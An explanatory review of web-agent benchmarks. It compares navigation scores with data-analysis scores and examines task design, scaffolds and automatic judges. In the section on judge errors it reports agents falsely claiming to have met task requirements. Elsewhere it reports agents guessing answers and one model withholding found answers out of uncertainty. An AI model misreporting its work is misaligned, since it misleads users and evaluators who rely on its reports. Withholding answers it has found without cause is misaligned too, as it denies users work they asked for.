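# Why web agents that score well on navigation benchmarks can fail multi-step data analysis

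## Web agents and the benchmarks that test them

A web agent is a language model connected to a browser. It reads a page, takes an action such as clicking or typing, and repeats this with the resulting page until it declares the task done. Researchers have tested these agents mainly on navigation benchmarks, which are sets of tasks such as finding an item in a shop, setting a filter or submitting a form. Scores on the best-known benchmarks rose to high levels between 2024 and 2026, but the same agents often failed at web data analysis, which involves finding data on the web, computing something with it and reporting the result.

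Browser Use is an open-source program that lets a language model operate a browser. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark of 870 data tasks on 29 websites, reports that Browser Use with OpenAI's GPT-4o completes about 80% of the tasks in the navigation benchmark WebVoyager but 12.9% of the tasks in WebDS. The WebVoyager figure varies from 80% to 89% within the paper, but even the lowest value leaves a gap of about 67 percentage points.

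### How a web agent works

A language model takes in text and images and outputs text, so it needs other software, called a scaffold, to operate a browser. The scaffold converts each page into input the model can read, carries out the actions the model specifies, and controls what information from earlier steps stays in the model's input.

Web agents commonly receive a page as an accessibility tree or a screenshot. An accessibility tree is a text outline in which each relevant element has a role, a label and a number. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives its model an example in which element 1744 is a link to a fax machine, 1749 is the text of its price and 1757 is the "Add to Cart" button. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) draws a numbered box around most of the interactive elements in a screenshot before giving it to the model, so that the model can refer to them by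 number.

The model then picks from a fixed list of actions. He et al. offer seven: click, type, scroll, wait, go back, jump to Google, and answer. The WebArena list adds hovering, key combinations, browser tabs and going straight to an address. Neither list has an action that computes anything, although WebArena provides a calculator and a scratchpad as extra websites the agent can visit.

In the notation of He and colleagues, the model M receives a context cₜ at step t, made up of the task, the record of earlier pages and actions, and the current page oₜ. It returns an action aₜ = M(cₜ). The browser environment E executes the action and returns the next page, oₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ, aₜ). The full record is the trajectory.

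A dictionary look-up from the same work shows the whole cycle. The task, written in Spanish, asks for the pronunciation and definition of "sostenibilidad" (sustainability) in the Cambridge Dictionary. The model receives a screenshot of the site, writes a short thought, and gives the command to type the word into box 14. The scaffold types it and presses Enter. The model then receives a new screenshot and clicks element 20. On the next screen, it uses the answer action to report the pronunciation, the noun's gender and the meaning. The task takes three steps and never requires the agent to carry a fact from one page to another.

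Scaffolds differ considerably in what they keep from earlier steps. The first WebArena agents saw only the task, the current page and their own previous action. He and colleagues keep all past thoughts and actions in the prompt but only the three latest observations, since a long record of old pages may confuse the model. The model therefore loses a number it saw ten pages ago unless it wrote the number down at the time. In Browser Use, as Hsu and colleagues ran it, the model keeps a short running note of its progress, such as "3 of 10 pages checked".

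Agents also work under a step limit, which was 30 in the first WebArena experiments and 15 in WebVoyager's. These limits can affect how scores compare. In a December 2024 company report, *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, Zunic reported that Browser Use scored 89.1% on WebVoyager. Its average run took more than 15 steps on nine of the fifteen sites, and 36 on Google Flights. If the two teams count steps alike, Browser Use achieved its higher score with a higher step limit.

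Harder tasks use up that budget fast. In *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on machine-generated websites, Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 12 browser actions on the easiest level and 45 on the hardest. Its input per task grew from about 133,000 tokens (fragments of words) to more than a million.

### WebArena

Zhou and colleagues wanted a test that other researchers could repeat exactly, which live websites do not allow. They went through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories, picked out four common kinds of site, and built a working site of each kind. The four are an online shop with about 90,000 products, a discussion forum filled with Reddit data, a GitLab server where programmers share code, and the back office of an online store. They also included a map and an offline copy of Wikipedia. Each site runs in a container, a sealed software package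 that anyone can reset to the same starting state.

The authors wrote the tasks themselves, aiming for goals that take more than one or two actions. They filled in the blanks in 241 templates to get 812 tasks, so many tasks closely resemble one another. Some require the agent to find information, such as when the user last bought shampoo. Others require it to reach a certain page, such as the list of merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to the user. A third group requires it to change something on a site, for instance by posting a question to the New York forum about whether one needs a car there.

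Scoring depends only on the outcome, so the agent can reach it by any route. When the task is a question, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer, and GPT-4 makes the comparison where the wording can vary. For other tasks, a program inspects the state of the site, checking, for example, whether a post appeared in the right forum and contains the right words. A few tasks are impossible by design, and the agent passes by recognising this. *WebArena Verified*, a later audit of all 812 tasks, found underspecified goals and brittle checkers.

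At launch, the best agent, which ran on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates and completed 78.24%, taking 110 seconds per task on average. Both scores partly reflect factors other than ability. GPT-4 scored 11.70% when its instructions told it to stop if it believed a task was impossible, because it gave up on more than half of the feasible tasks. Half of the students' failures were slips, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time or leaving out one of two requested items.

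The benchmark remains in use. *Web$hell* (2026) evaluates agents on 789 of the tasks in their repaired form.

### WebVoyager

WebVoyager (He et al., 2024) uses the live web instead, even though pages change and pop-ups get in the way. It covers 15 well-known sites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub, ESPN and Google Flights, and excludes any that require a login.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the tasks. The team started with examples rewritten from an older benchmark, had the model produce about 100 similar ones, and corrected these by hand. The model then generated the rest from the growing pool, for a total of 643 tasks, or a little over 40 per site. People checked that the tasks did not repeat each other much and that the answer to each was available on its website. The second check probably shaped the benchmark more than the team intended, because a task passes most easily when a page already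 displays the answer.

The published examples fit that description. One asks for a green Xbox controller on Amazon with a rating above four stars. Another asks for the cheapest hotel room in Jakarta for two adults for three nights from January 1, and a third asks for the Apple store nearest a given zip code where a customer can pick up an iPad cover. In each case the agent has to use the site's search boxes, calendars and filters until the answer is on the screen, and then copy it. Another task calls for simplifying a fifth-degree polynomial, but the agent uses Wolfram Alpha, which does the algebra.

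Because live pages change and many of the questions are open-ended, only 22.3% of the tasks have a fixed set of correct answers. Human graders therefore read each trajectory and gave it a yes or no verdict, which produced the WebVoyager agent's launch score of 59.1%. Besides using human graders, He and colleagues tested GPT-4V as an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether the agent completed the task. It agreed with the human verdicts on 85.3% of a 300-task sample when given every screenshot, and on 75.3% when given only the last. The judge costs much less than human graders, and Yuan and colleagues list it as the benchmark's scoring method.

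### A data analysis task beside them

Hsu and colleagues define a web data science task as one in which the agent gathers raw data from websites, analyses it and, in some cases, acts on the result. In one of their examples, the agent must analyse tourist arrivals by region for 2010, 2015 and 2020, fit an exponential growth model for Africa, forecast arrivals for 2030 and compare the forecast with a linear model's.

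The work has four stages. The agent first retrieves a page or file that has arrivals by region for the right years. It then extracts the African figures from the right rows and in the right units. Next, it computes the forecasts by fitting the two curves and extending them to 2030. Finally, it reports both forecasts and says how they differ.

The stages depend on each other. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that arrivals were 50, 60 and 72 million. The exponential model then gives about 104 million for 2030 and the straight line about 94 million. If the agent navigates correctly and fits both models correctly but misreads the last figure as 62 million, the forecasts fall to about 79 and 75 million.

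Set out by stage, the sample tasks look like this:

| Task | Retrieval | Extraction | Computation | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the to-do page (WebArena) | one click | none | none | none |
| Green Xbox controller (WebVoyager) | search and filter | one product and its rating | none | one line |
| Last shampoo purchase (WebArena) | order history | order dates | pick the latest | one date |
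| Successful orders per month, January to May 2023 (WebArena) | store records | dates and statuses of orders | five counts | five numbers |
| African tourism forecast (WebDS) | data by region and year | three or more figures | two fitted models, two forecasts | a comparison |

The to-do page and the monthly order counts come from the documentation of *WebArena-Verified*, a repaired release of WebArena by the software company ServiceNow. They show that WebArena is more mixed than the label "navigation benchmark" suggests. Another of its tasks is to find the customer with the most cancelled orders, which also requires counting.

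Some WebArena tasks span several sites as well. In one, the agent must find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map, plan a route and write it into a file on GitLab. A hop is a source that the answer needs information from, and this task is multi-hop because it needs more than one. Hsu and colleagues say that WebArena has both multi-hop and multi-site tasks and that WebVoyager has neither.

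Cross-site tasks are a small part of WebArena, though. *SkillAny* (2026) removed all of them and had 764 tasks left, so it removed 48, or 6%. All 48 appear to be in ServiceNow's *Hard Subset*, a selection of 258 difficult tasks, compared with roughly a quarter of the single-site tasks. ServiceNow also selected for coverage of the sites, so difficulty may not be the only reason the subset includes so many cross-site tasks.

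WebArena tasks also require little computation. The five monthly counts add up to 38 orders. To find the best-selling product of 2022, the agent needs to locate and use the function in the store's back office that generates the report.

Some WebDS tasks resemble those in the navigation tests. Of its 870 tasks, 344 are single-hop questions, such as what the lowest price of Apple shares was between 2000 and 2020. For these, most of the task is finding the right chart or table.

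### What a score can mean

The usual measure on all these benchmarks is the success rate, the share of tasks that the agent fully completes, with no credit for partial completion. An agent that finds the tourism data and fits both models correctly but misreads one figure scores the same as an agent that never leaves the first page. Hsu and colleagues add a score from 1 to 5 to recover some of this detail.

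A success rate also depends on the task distribution, meaning the mix of task types in a benchmark or in what people ask agents to do in real use. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini completed 73.8% of their tasks in information retrieval and analysis but 50.4% of those in enterprise processes. The choice of tasks alone could change this model's overall benchmark score by twenty points.

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so close to the highest achievable score that it no longer separates them. That score can be well below 100%. Zunic removed 55 WebVoyager tasks before calculating the 89.1%, after finding that some had become impossible as the sites changed.

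Construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure, is the hardest property to establish. A high WebVoyager score is decent evidence that an agent can find and filter things on 15 popular websites, but it is much less clear that the score reflects a general ability to do work on the web. Zunic, announcing what the company called a state-of-the-art result, wrote that WebVoyager mostly tests planning and leaves out the ability to understand complicated sites, and asked readers for a better dataset.

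## The same agents scored on navigation and on data analysis

The most direct way to check whether agents that score well on navigation also do well on data analysis is to test the same agents on both. Two benchmarks, WebDS and GTA, make this comparison possible. WebDS includes scores for Browser Use, which led on WebVoyager, and for AgentOccam, the leading open-source agent on WebArena in May 2025. GTA, published in 2026, tests the same two scaffolds on questions that each need more than one web page. The agents did much worse on both benchmarks than on the navigation tests, though the reasons are not straightforward.

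### The design of WebDS

Hsu and colleagues interviewed eight people, including journalists and data scientists, about the data they regularly need. From the interviews they derived two broad kinds of task: creating a product, such as a report, and answering an analytical question. They then reviewed 100 freely accessible websites and kept 29. Each site had to be commonly used for data analysis, and no more than two sites could present their data in the same way. The 29 include FRED (a US database of economic statistics), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), Our World in Data and the music database MusicBrainz. Two of the sites, a shop and a copy of Reddit, come from WebArena, but the tasks on them are new.

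Eight of the authors wrote the tasks by hand. A second review checked that each task was solvable and clearly worded and that its reference answer was right. The paper represents each task as a chain of functions, f = f_α ∘ f_a ∘ f_d, in which f_d gathers the data, f_a analyses it and f_α carries out any action.

Each task has one or more of seven labels, which determine its difficulty tier. A task is easy if it stays on one website and has none of four properties: drawing on several sources, using data with no clear text form (such as images), requiring an action, or requiring a tool such as Python. A task on one website with one of these properties is medium. A task is hard if it has two or more of them or needs more than one website. There are 247 easy, 275 medium and 348 hard tasks.

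The tiers therefore do not measure how often anyone fails. Deleting one user's review from a product page counts as medium because it requires an action, although it involves no analysis and would fit in WebArena. WebDS has 97 single-hop action tasks, so it is not purely a test of data analysis.

The benchmark has a live version and a frozen version. The main scores come from the live version, in which agents work on the real websites and the team records every trajectory so that others can inspect it. The frozen version holds copies of some of the sites in containers like WebArena's. The team has published 470 of the tasks and kept 400 private to limit the risk that developers tune their agents to the test.

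### Scoring and its human check

If a task has a reference answer, a language model compares the agent's final answer or action with it and marks the attempt as a success or failure. An LLM judge also scores the whole trajectory, using a summary of it, from 1 (major errors and no progress) to 5 (fully meets the request). This scale suits open-ended tasks such as writing a report.

Computer science undergraduates independently rated a random sample of 400 runs, and their verdicts matched the automatic judge's in 93% of cases. Hsu and colleagues also ran the judge five times on each of 800 tasks, and it gave the same verdict all five times on 96.3% of them.

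The 93% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks because most runs fail. For an agent that succeeds 13% of the time, a judge that marked every run as a failure would be right 87% of the time. Still, the check puts a rough limit on how much the judge's errors could change the result. If the sample represents the best agents' runs and every disagreement was a success that the judge missed, a score of 13% would rise to about 20%, which is still far below 80%.

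### The scores

| Agent | Overall | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean judge score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in the original WebArena scaffold | 1.0% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.11 |
| AgentOccam | 4.8% | 11.3% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 1.66 |
| Browser Use with GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.9% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 2.17 |
| Browser Use with Qwen2.5-72B | 13.2% | 21.9% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 2.04 |
| Browser Use with GPT-5.1 | 22.2% | 38.1% | 15.1% | 14.3% | 2.14 |

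The paper gives inconsistent scores for both WebVoyager and WebDS. The abstract reports 80% on WebVoyager and 15% on WebDS, the introduction 81.1% and 13.2%, and the main results 89% and 12.9%. A figure caption gives another WebVoyager score, 81.9%, and notes that it is for GPT-4 because no verified GPT-4o result exists. In the results table, 12.9% is the WebDS score with GPT-4o and 13.2% is the score with Qwen2.5-72B (an open model from Alibaba), but no agent has a score of 15%. The inconsistency is careless, but the gap is at least 65 percentage points in every pair.

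AgentOccam, a scaffold that removes actions models rarely use well and trims repetitive text from pages, fell from 45.7% on WebArena to 4.8% on WebDS. Hsu and colleagues describe the 45.7% as a GPT-4o result, but *AgentOccam* (2024) reports it for GPT-4 Turbo, using a variant in which a second call to the model picks the best of several proposed actions. Without that step, the agent scored 43.1%. It is unclear which variant ran on WebDS, but the 2.6-point difference between them is small compared with the drop of about 40 points.

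AgentOccam raised the overall score on WebArena but did not measurably improve results on tasks that span several sites. With the same model, the original WebArena agent completed 16.5% of all tasks and AgentOccam completed 43.1%. On the 48 multi-site tasks, the original agent completed eight (16.7%) and AgentOccam completed seven (14.6%). Part of the reason may be that AgentOccam removed the actions for handling browser tabs and instead gave the agent a way to return to a home page.

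Multi-website tasks were hard on WebDS too. Hsu and colleagues report these success rates for Browser Use with GPT-4o:

| Task label | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text documents | 18.1% |
| Question answering | 13.7% |
| Action required | 13.2% |
| Several sources within one site | 11.6% |
| Data with no clear text form | 10.1% |
| Structured data, such as tables | 9.4% |
| Tool use | 8.0% |
| Several websites | 6.6% |

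The rate for tasks that needed several sources within one site was 11.6%, close to the overall 12.9%. The rate halved for tasks that needed several websites, and it was also low for tasks that needed tools or tables. But these groups overlap heavily. A task may use a table, need Python and span two sites, and the paper does not separate the effects.

Browser Use with GPT-4o did better on hard tasks than on medium ones. The easy tier is the most informative because its tasks most resemble those of WebVoyager, and Browser Use completed only 21.9% of them. The agent's score also varied widely by subject, at 34.5% on energy and climate sites but 4.0% on university sites.

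### Whether a better model helps

Browser Use did about equally well with Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, with scores that differed by two or three tasks out of 870. Hsu and colleagues concluded that raw model capability is not the main bottleneck, and that the problem is how agents turn their reasoning into actions on a page. This inference was weak, because a tie between two models of similar strength is poor evidence about how a much stronger one would do.

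The published version of the paper includes a stronger model, GPT-5.1. In what the paper presents as the same scaffold, success rose from 12.9% to 22.2%, or about 80 more tasks. If the runs are treated as independent samples, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be chance. The paper still makes the claim about capability, and its conclusion still gives 13% as the limit for current agents.

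A narrower version of the claim may be right. Most of the gain came on easy tasks, where success rose from 21.9% to 38.1%. On hard tasks it rose by 3.1 points, with a standard error of about 2.5, so there may have been no real improvement. The mean judge score did not rise. If every success earned a 5, the failed runs averaged about 1.8 with GPT-4o and 1.3 with GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 would then have finished more tasks but made less progress on those it failed, an odd pattern that could be partly due to how the judge assigns scores.

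The scaffold mattered more than the model in these tests. GPT-4o completed 1.0% of the tasks in the original WebArena scaffold and 12.9% in Browser Use, while Qwen2.5-72B completed 1.2% and 13.2%. The paper's text also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-5.1 in the WebArena scaffold, among the systems tested, but the results table has no scores for them. Those scores would help separate the scaffold's effect from the model's. The table also doesn't include any of the stronger models released since GPT-5.1.

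### The human baseline

Six people with data science experience attempted some of the tasks. They had the same browser environment and tools as the agents, one warm-up task, and at most 30 minutes per task. Hsu and colleagues report that the participants completed 90%, plus or minus 3%.

The paper does not give the number of tasks or explain the margin. If 3% is one standard error, then n = 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03², or about 100 attempts. If it is a 95% confidence interval, n is closer to 400. Either number would be enough to show that most of these tasks are solvable. Six people are too few to show how much performance varies from one analyst to another.

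The participants did only tasks with reference answers, so the 90% does not cover open-ended work such as writing a policy brief. The most comparable agent scores are for question answering, where Browser Use scored 13.7% with GPT-4o and 15.8% with Qwen2.5-72B, so the restriction barely changes the gap for the older models. The paper has no separate question-answering score for GPT-5.1, but that model's overall score of 22.2% would leave a gap of about 68 points, somewhat less than the "over 75" in the text.

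On WebArena, graduate students completed 78% of the tasks they tried. People did at least as well on WebDS, while AgentOccam's score on WebDS was about a tenth of its score on WebArena. The comparison is rough, because the WebDS participants had relevant training and may have spent far longer on each task. But it suggests that something in WebDS is much harder for agents than for people who know how to work with data.

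### GTA and its generated tasks

*GTA* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks written by software. Its first author, Tenghao Huang, is also an author of WebDS, so *GTA* is not a fully independent second test.

The method treats a website as a graph G = (V, E), where each node in V is a page and each edge in E is a link from one page to another. A task is T = ⟨q, A, P*⟩, made up of a question q, its answer A, and a minimal path P* of pages that leads to the answer. For each page v on the path, evidence(v) is the part of its content that the answer depends on. A task is multi-hop of order n if

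|{v ∈ P* : evidence(v) ≠ ∅}| ≥ n, with n > 1.

Only pages with necessary evidence count toward a task's order. In one published task, the agent must find which of two baseball players, Derek Hill or Caleb Ferguson, has more career strikeouts. If the path runs from a sports site's home page through a list of players to each man's profile, it has four pages, but the task has order two because only the profiles hold evidence. The definition is stricter about which pages count than the hand-assigned WebDS labels.

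To make such tasks, the program crawls a site and stores its pages. It takes one page and randomly picks another with related content. GPT-5.1 then writes a question that requires both pages. Further model calls reject questions that merely join two unrelated ones with "and", questions with more than one possible answer, and answers that the pages do not support. The program also confirms that a path to the answer exists. The team generated 5,000 tasks within single sites and 600 across health or finance sites, at roughly 10 cents each.

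Since each question starts from two pages, most of the tasks probably have two hops, which is few for a benchmark with "long-horizon" in its title. The published examples also require very little computation. One asks for the combined price of two pairs of football boots ($110 plus $130) and which pair has the better customer rating. GTA is therefore more a test of combining pages than of data analysis, which is useful here because the WebDS scores mix the two.

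People checked 100 of the generated reference answers against the source pages and found 87% of them correct. The paper reports human performance of 85% on the tasks, but not who took part or how many tasks they did. If about 13% of all the reference answers are wrong or unclear, a perfect solver would score about 87%, so people may already be close to the highest achievable score.

### The GTA scores

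Huang and colleagues ran two agents, Browser Use and AgentOccam, both with GPT-4o. They report scores of up to 82% on WebVoyager and 45% on Mind2Web, an older navigation benchmark. On the researchers' own single-site tasks, the two agents often scored below 20% to 30%. The 82% figure is nearly identical to one in the WebDS paper and may come from earlier work rather than a new run.

For tasks across two sites, the team reports three pairs for Browser Use:

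| Sites | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic and WebMD | 12.5% |
| CDC and WebMD | 8.2% |
| Drugs.com and CVS Health | 4.2% |

The low cross-site scores may partly reflect how difficult health sites are for Browser Use. Huang and colleagues take these numbers as confirmation that combining sites is a distinct difficulty, but the agent did no better on two health sites tested alone, completing 8.2% of the tasks on the CDC's site and 6.0% on that of the National Institutes of Health. A fair test would compare the score on each pair of sites with the scores on both of those sites alone, which the paper does not do.

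Another limitation is that the agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, although the team used the much newer GPT-5.1 to write the questions. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 added about nine points on WebDS, so the GTA scores are good evidence about older agents but probably understate how well a current one would do.

For comparison, a language model answered questions using only the text snippets in Google's search results. It succeeded on 95% of the information questions in AgentTrek and 100% of those in NNetNav, two other sets of machine-generated web tasks, but on only 14% of the GTA tasks. Most GTA questions therefore require opening pages. Even with a full browser, Browser Use scored below 14% on several of the health sites.

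### The criticism of WebDS

Huang and colleagues argue that WebDS consists largely of factual lookups and comparisons of two items. Their examples include finding the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases in California in 2022 and determining whether Brazil's or Indonesia's population grew faster in 2020. Raters who saw 20 tasks from each benchmark scored WebDS at 1.90 and GTA at 2.35 for complexity, on a scale from 1 to 3. Agreement between raters was only fair.

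This is partly true, since single-hop questions alone make up 40% of WebDS. But "largely" seems too strong, because 348 of the 870 tasks are in the hard tier and some require regressions or forecasts. The search-snippet method would have been a good way to settle this, but the team did not report a result for it on WebDS.

The team also criticizes WebDS for covering few pages. It counts the main sections of a website, such as product details or a team roster, and calculates what share of them the tasks use. It reports 11.0% for WebDS and 77% to 81% for GTA. The WebDS figure comes from Casper, a mattress retailer that is not in Hsu and colleagues' list of websites, so it is unclear what the figure means for WebDS. High coverage is also almost guaranteed for GTA, because its program generates tasks from a systematic crawl of each site.

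If WebDS consists largely of simple lookups, its scores are more puzzling, because an agent that succeeds on four out of five WebVoyager tasks should find such lookups easy. Either the lookups are harder for agents than they appear, or something other than the tasks accounts for part of the drop in scores.

### What else changes between the tests

The newer benchmarks differ from WebVoyager and WebArena in their tasks, websites, graders and agent settings. The gap between an agent's scores on an older and a newer benchmark reflects the combined effect of all four. There is enough information to draw some conclusions about each factor, but not to calculate how much each one contributes to the gap.

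WebDS reuses WebArena's shop and its copy of Reddit. *AgentOccam* reports that its agent completed 40.6% of the shop tasks and 61.3% of the Reddit tasks on WebArena. On the e-commerce and forum tasks in WebDS, the same agent completed 2.2%, or one task in 45. Those tasks appear to cover the same two sites and one stock-market site, although the WebDS paper's list of sites puts Reddit under another heading. If this reading is right, unfamiliar websites cannot be the main reason for the agent's lower score on WebDS.

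The graders differ in ways that could make the measured gap too large or too small. Zunic reviewed by hand the WebVoyager runs that the automatic judge had marked "failed" or "unknown" and corrected the verdicts. The runs marked as successes did not get the same review, so the corrections were more likely to raise the score than to lower it. WebArena relies mainly on fixed rules, and *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of automatic graders for web agents, found that such rules tend to underreport success. AgentOccam's true WebArena score may therefore be above 45.7%, which would make its drop larger.

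The Browser Use agent tested on WebDS also differed from the one tested on WebVoyager. Hsu and colleagues changed how it finds links, because the standard version missed some, and listed every available action in its instructions. They also gave it tools to load data files and run Python. These changes should have helped. The software versions differ too. The WebVoyager result is from December 2024, while the WebDS paper dates its copy to April 2026, probably an error for April 2025, since the first results appeared later in 2025.

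Settings like these can change a score considerably. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and found that the choice of scaffold drastically affected accuracy and cost. One of the nine benchmarks, Online-Mind2Web, tests navigation on 136 popular live websites. According to the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page, GPT-5 scored 42.3% there with a scaffold called SeeAct and 32.0% with another called Browser Use, but Claude models did better with Browser Use. A ten-point effect is large when ranking agents, though small compared with the drop from WebVoyager to WebDS.

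The same project provides a cleaner comparison than either WebDS or GTA, because it ran Browser Use with the same models on two kinds of test. AssistantBench has research tasks that take a person several minutes of browsing, such as analysing market trends or planning travel. The leaderboard's *Browser-Use* page has ten model settings with scores on both:

| Model | Online-Mind2Web (navigation) | AssistantBench (research) |
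|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 39.3% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 32.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | 2.6% |
| o3, medium reasoning | 29.0% | 38.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.3% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 18.3% | 28.1% |

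Six of the ten models scored lower on research than on navigation, some of them much lower. The other four scored higher, and all four are OpenAI models trained to reason at length before answering. The model with the lowest navigation score has the third-highest research score. In WebDS and GTA, by contrast, every agent with a navigation score did worse than it had on navigation. At least across these models, a navigation score seems to be a poor guide to research ability and can either overstate or understate it.

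The comparison has its own weaknesses. The *AssistantBench Leaderboard* covers only 33 tasks, so a score near 30% has a standard error of about eight points. The gains of the four OpenAI models could therefore be mostly luck, though DeepSeek V3's 30-point fall is too large to be. The agents also get conflicting instructions for when they cannot find the information. AssistantBench's instructions are to leave the answer blank, while the scaffold's are to give an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Kapoor and colleagues found that models sometimes returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which was scored as a wrong answer. They also found that some agents scored higher by guessing from common patterns, whereas Claude Opus 4.1 withheld answers even after finding the right information, because of uncertainty about whether the information was sufficient.

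## Audits of the navigation scores

The size of the drop from navigation to data analysis depends on how accurate the navigation scores are. If Browser Use completed far fewer than 89% of the WebVoyager tasks, part of its fall to 12.9% on WebDS comes from an inflated starting score. Several teams have checked the navigation scores and found that shortcuts and lenient grading made them too high on WebVoyager, while wrong answer keys and rigid scoring rules mostly made them too low on WebArena.

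### Shortcuts in WebVoyager

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, suspected that many WebVoyager tasks require little use of a website. To test this, they built a simple agent that searches Google, opens a result and checks whether the page contains the answer, without using the site's menus, filters or forms. They ran it on 100 tasks drawn from across WebVoyager's 15 sites, graded the results by hand, and found that it solved 51%.

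With 100 tasks, the standard error is five percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 41% and 61%. Using Google is legitimate, since He and colleagues gave their own agent an action for it. But success on a task that one search can answer is poor evidence that an agent can operate a website.

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) read all 643 tasks for *Emergence WebVoyager* and judged only about 15% of them to be this easy. Their examples include the men's 100 metres world record and the release date of a Marvel film, which a language model may know without opening a browser. The search agent succeeded on a much higher share of the tasks, which suggests that people miss many shortcuts when they only read the tasks.

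### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues then built a harder benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. They checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, an older collection that crowd workers wrote for real websites, and found that 47% of the tasks no longer worked or had outdated reference solutions. They kept 167 of the original tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones for busy websites. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 sites and excludes ambiguous tasks and sites that block bots.

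The difficulty levels depend on how many steps a person needed. The 83 easy tasks took at most five steps, the 143 medium ones took six to ten, and the 74 hard ones took eleven or more. The simple search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, including nearly half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones.

The team tested six agents, starting each on the right website and telling it not to use Google Search. At least two people graded every run from the actions and screenshots, and a third settled disagreements.

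| Agent | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people | Reported WebVoyager score |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (OpenAI) | 61.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 (Anthropic) | 56.3% | – |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | – |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 (Anthropic) | 29.0% | 56.0% |
| Agent-E (Emergence AI) | 28.0% | 73.2% |

The Operator figure comes from OpenAI's announcement *Computer-Using Agent*, named after the model behind Operator. The 56.0% figure is weaker evidence than the others. According to Steel.dev, which runs a leaderboard of web agents, it comes from a sample of 50 tasks reported on another company's website.

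In tests by Xue and colleagues, Browser Use scored 59 points lower than it had on WebVoyager, and no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024. They conclude that the earlier results were over-optimistic, and attribute this to WebVoyager's narrow range of tasks, the shortcuts it allows and its automatic judge.

But Agent-E's score fell by 45 points even though people graded it on both benchmarks, according to Akkil and colleagues' table of earlier evaluations, so the judge cannot be the main reason for the drop. The agent or its underlying model may have changed between the two tests, but harder tasks and the ban on Google probably explain most of a drop this large.

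Operator's results by difficulty fit this explanation. It completed 83.1% of the easy tasks on Online-Mind2Web, close to its 87.0% on WebVoyager. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks. The six agents' average success rate fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard. A WebVoyager score near 90% may therefore be roughly right for tasks that take a person five steps or fewer, and misleading mainly when people apply it to web tasks in general.

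### How the judges erred

Xue and colleagues found that a GPT-4o version of the WebVoyager judge agreed with people on only 73.9% of Online-Mind2Web runs, averaged over five agents, compared with 85.3% in the original WebVoyager study. For Browser Use, agreement was 71.3%.

The team identified two causes. First, the judge uses the agent's final answer, and agents sometimes reported meeting requirements that they had not met. The judge often accepted these false reports and passed failed runs. Second, the judge receives every screenshot, which works badly for long runs. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots, and agreement fell as its runs grew longer.

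The team's alternative, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists the requirements for success. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot and scores its relevance from 1 to 5. Only screenshots at or above a set threshold go forward.
3. It reads the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

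WebJudge does not use the agent's final answer, which removes the main source of false passes. This works for navigation because a screenshot can show that the agent set the right filter or reached the right page. It would work much less well for data analysis, where the answer may be a forecast or an average that never appears on any page.

WebJudge agreed with people on 83.6% of runs when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. A smaller version, with a model trained to pick out the screenshots, reached 87.0%. Despite the similar agreement rates, WebJudge overestimated all six agents with GPT-4o, by 7.8 points on average, and underestimated all six with o4-mini, by 3.8 points on average. With GPT-4o, it gave Operator 71.8% instead of 61.3%.

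Two equations separate the errors. Let FP be the share of all runs that the judge wrongly passes, and FN the share that it wrongly fails. Then

disagreement = FP + FN

judged score − true score = FP − FN.

An agreement rate alone can't show whether a judge inflates a score. For Browser Use, the GPT-4o version of the judge disagreed with people on 18.6% of runs and scored the agent 10.1 points too high, so it wrongly passed about 14% of runs and wrongly failed about 4%. The o4-mini version wrongly passed about 3% and wrongly failed about 7%.

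Some WebVoyager scores also remain high when people grade them. Google's Project Mariner scored 83.5%, with three people voting on each task, and 90.5% when it could explore several paths before committing to one. The company Convergence reported 82% after people checked every verdict.

### Different versions of the same test

Besides reading the tasks, Akkil and colleagues compared how developers had run WebVoyager. They found 11 shortcomings, some in the wording of the tasks and others in the procedures. The differences are large enough that the published scores don't belong in a single ranking:

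| Agent | Tasks | Grading | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | all 643 | people | 73.2% |
| Convergence | 640 | LLM judge, with every verdict checked by people | 82% |
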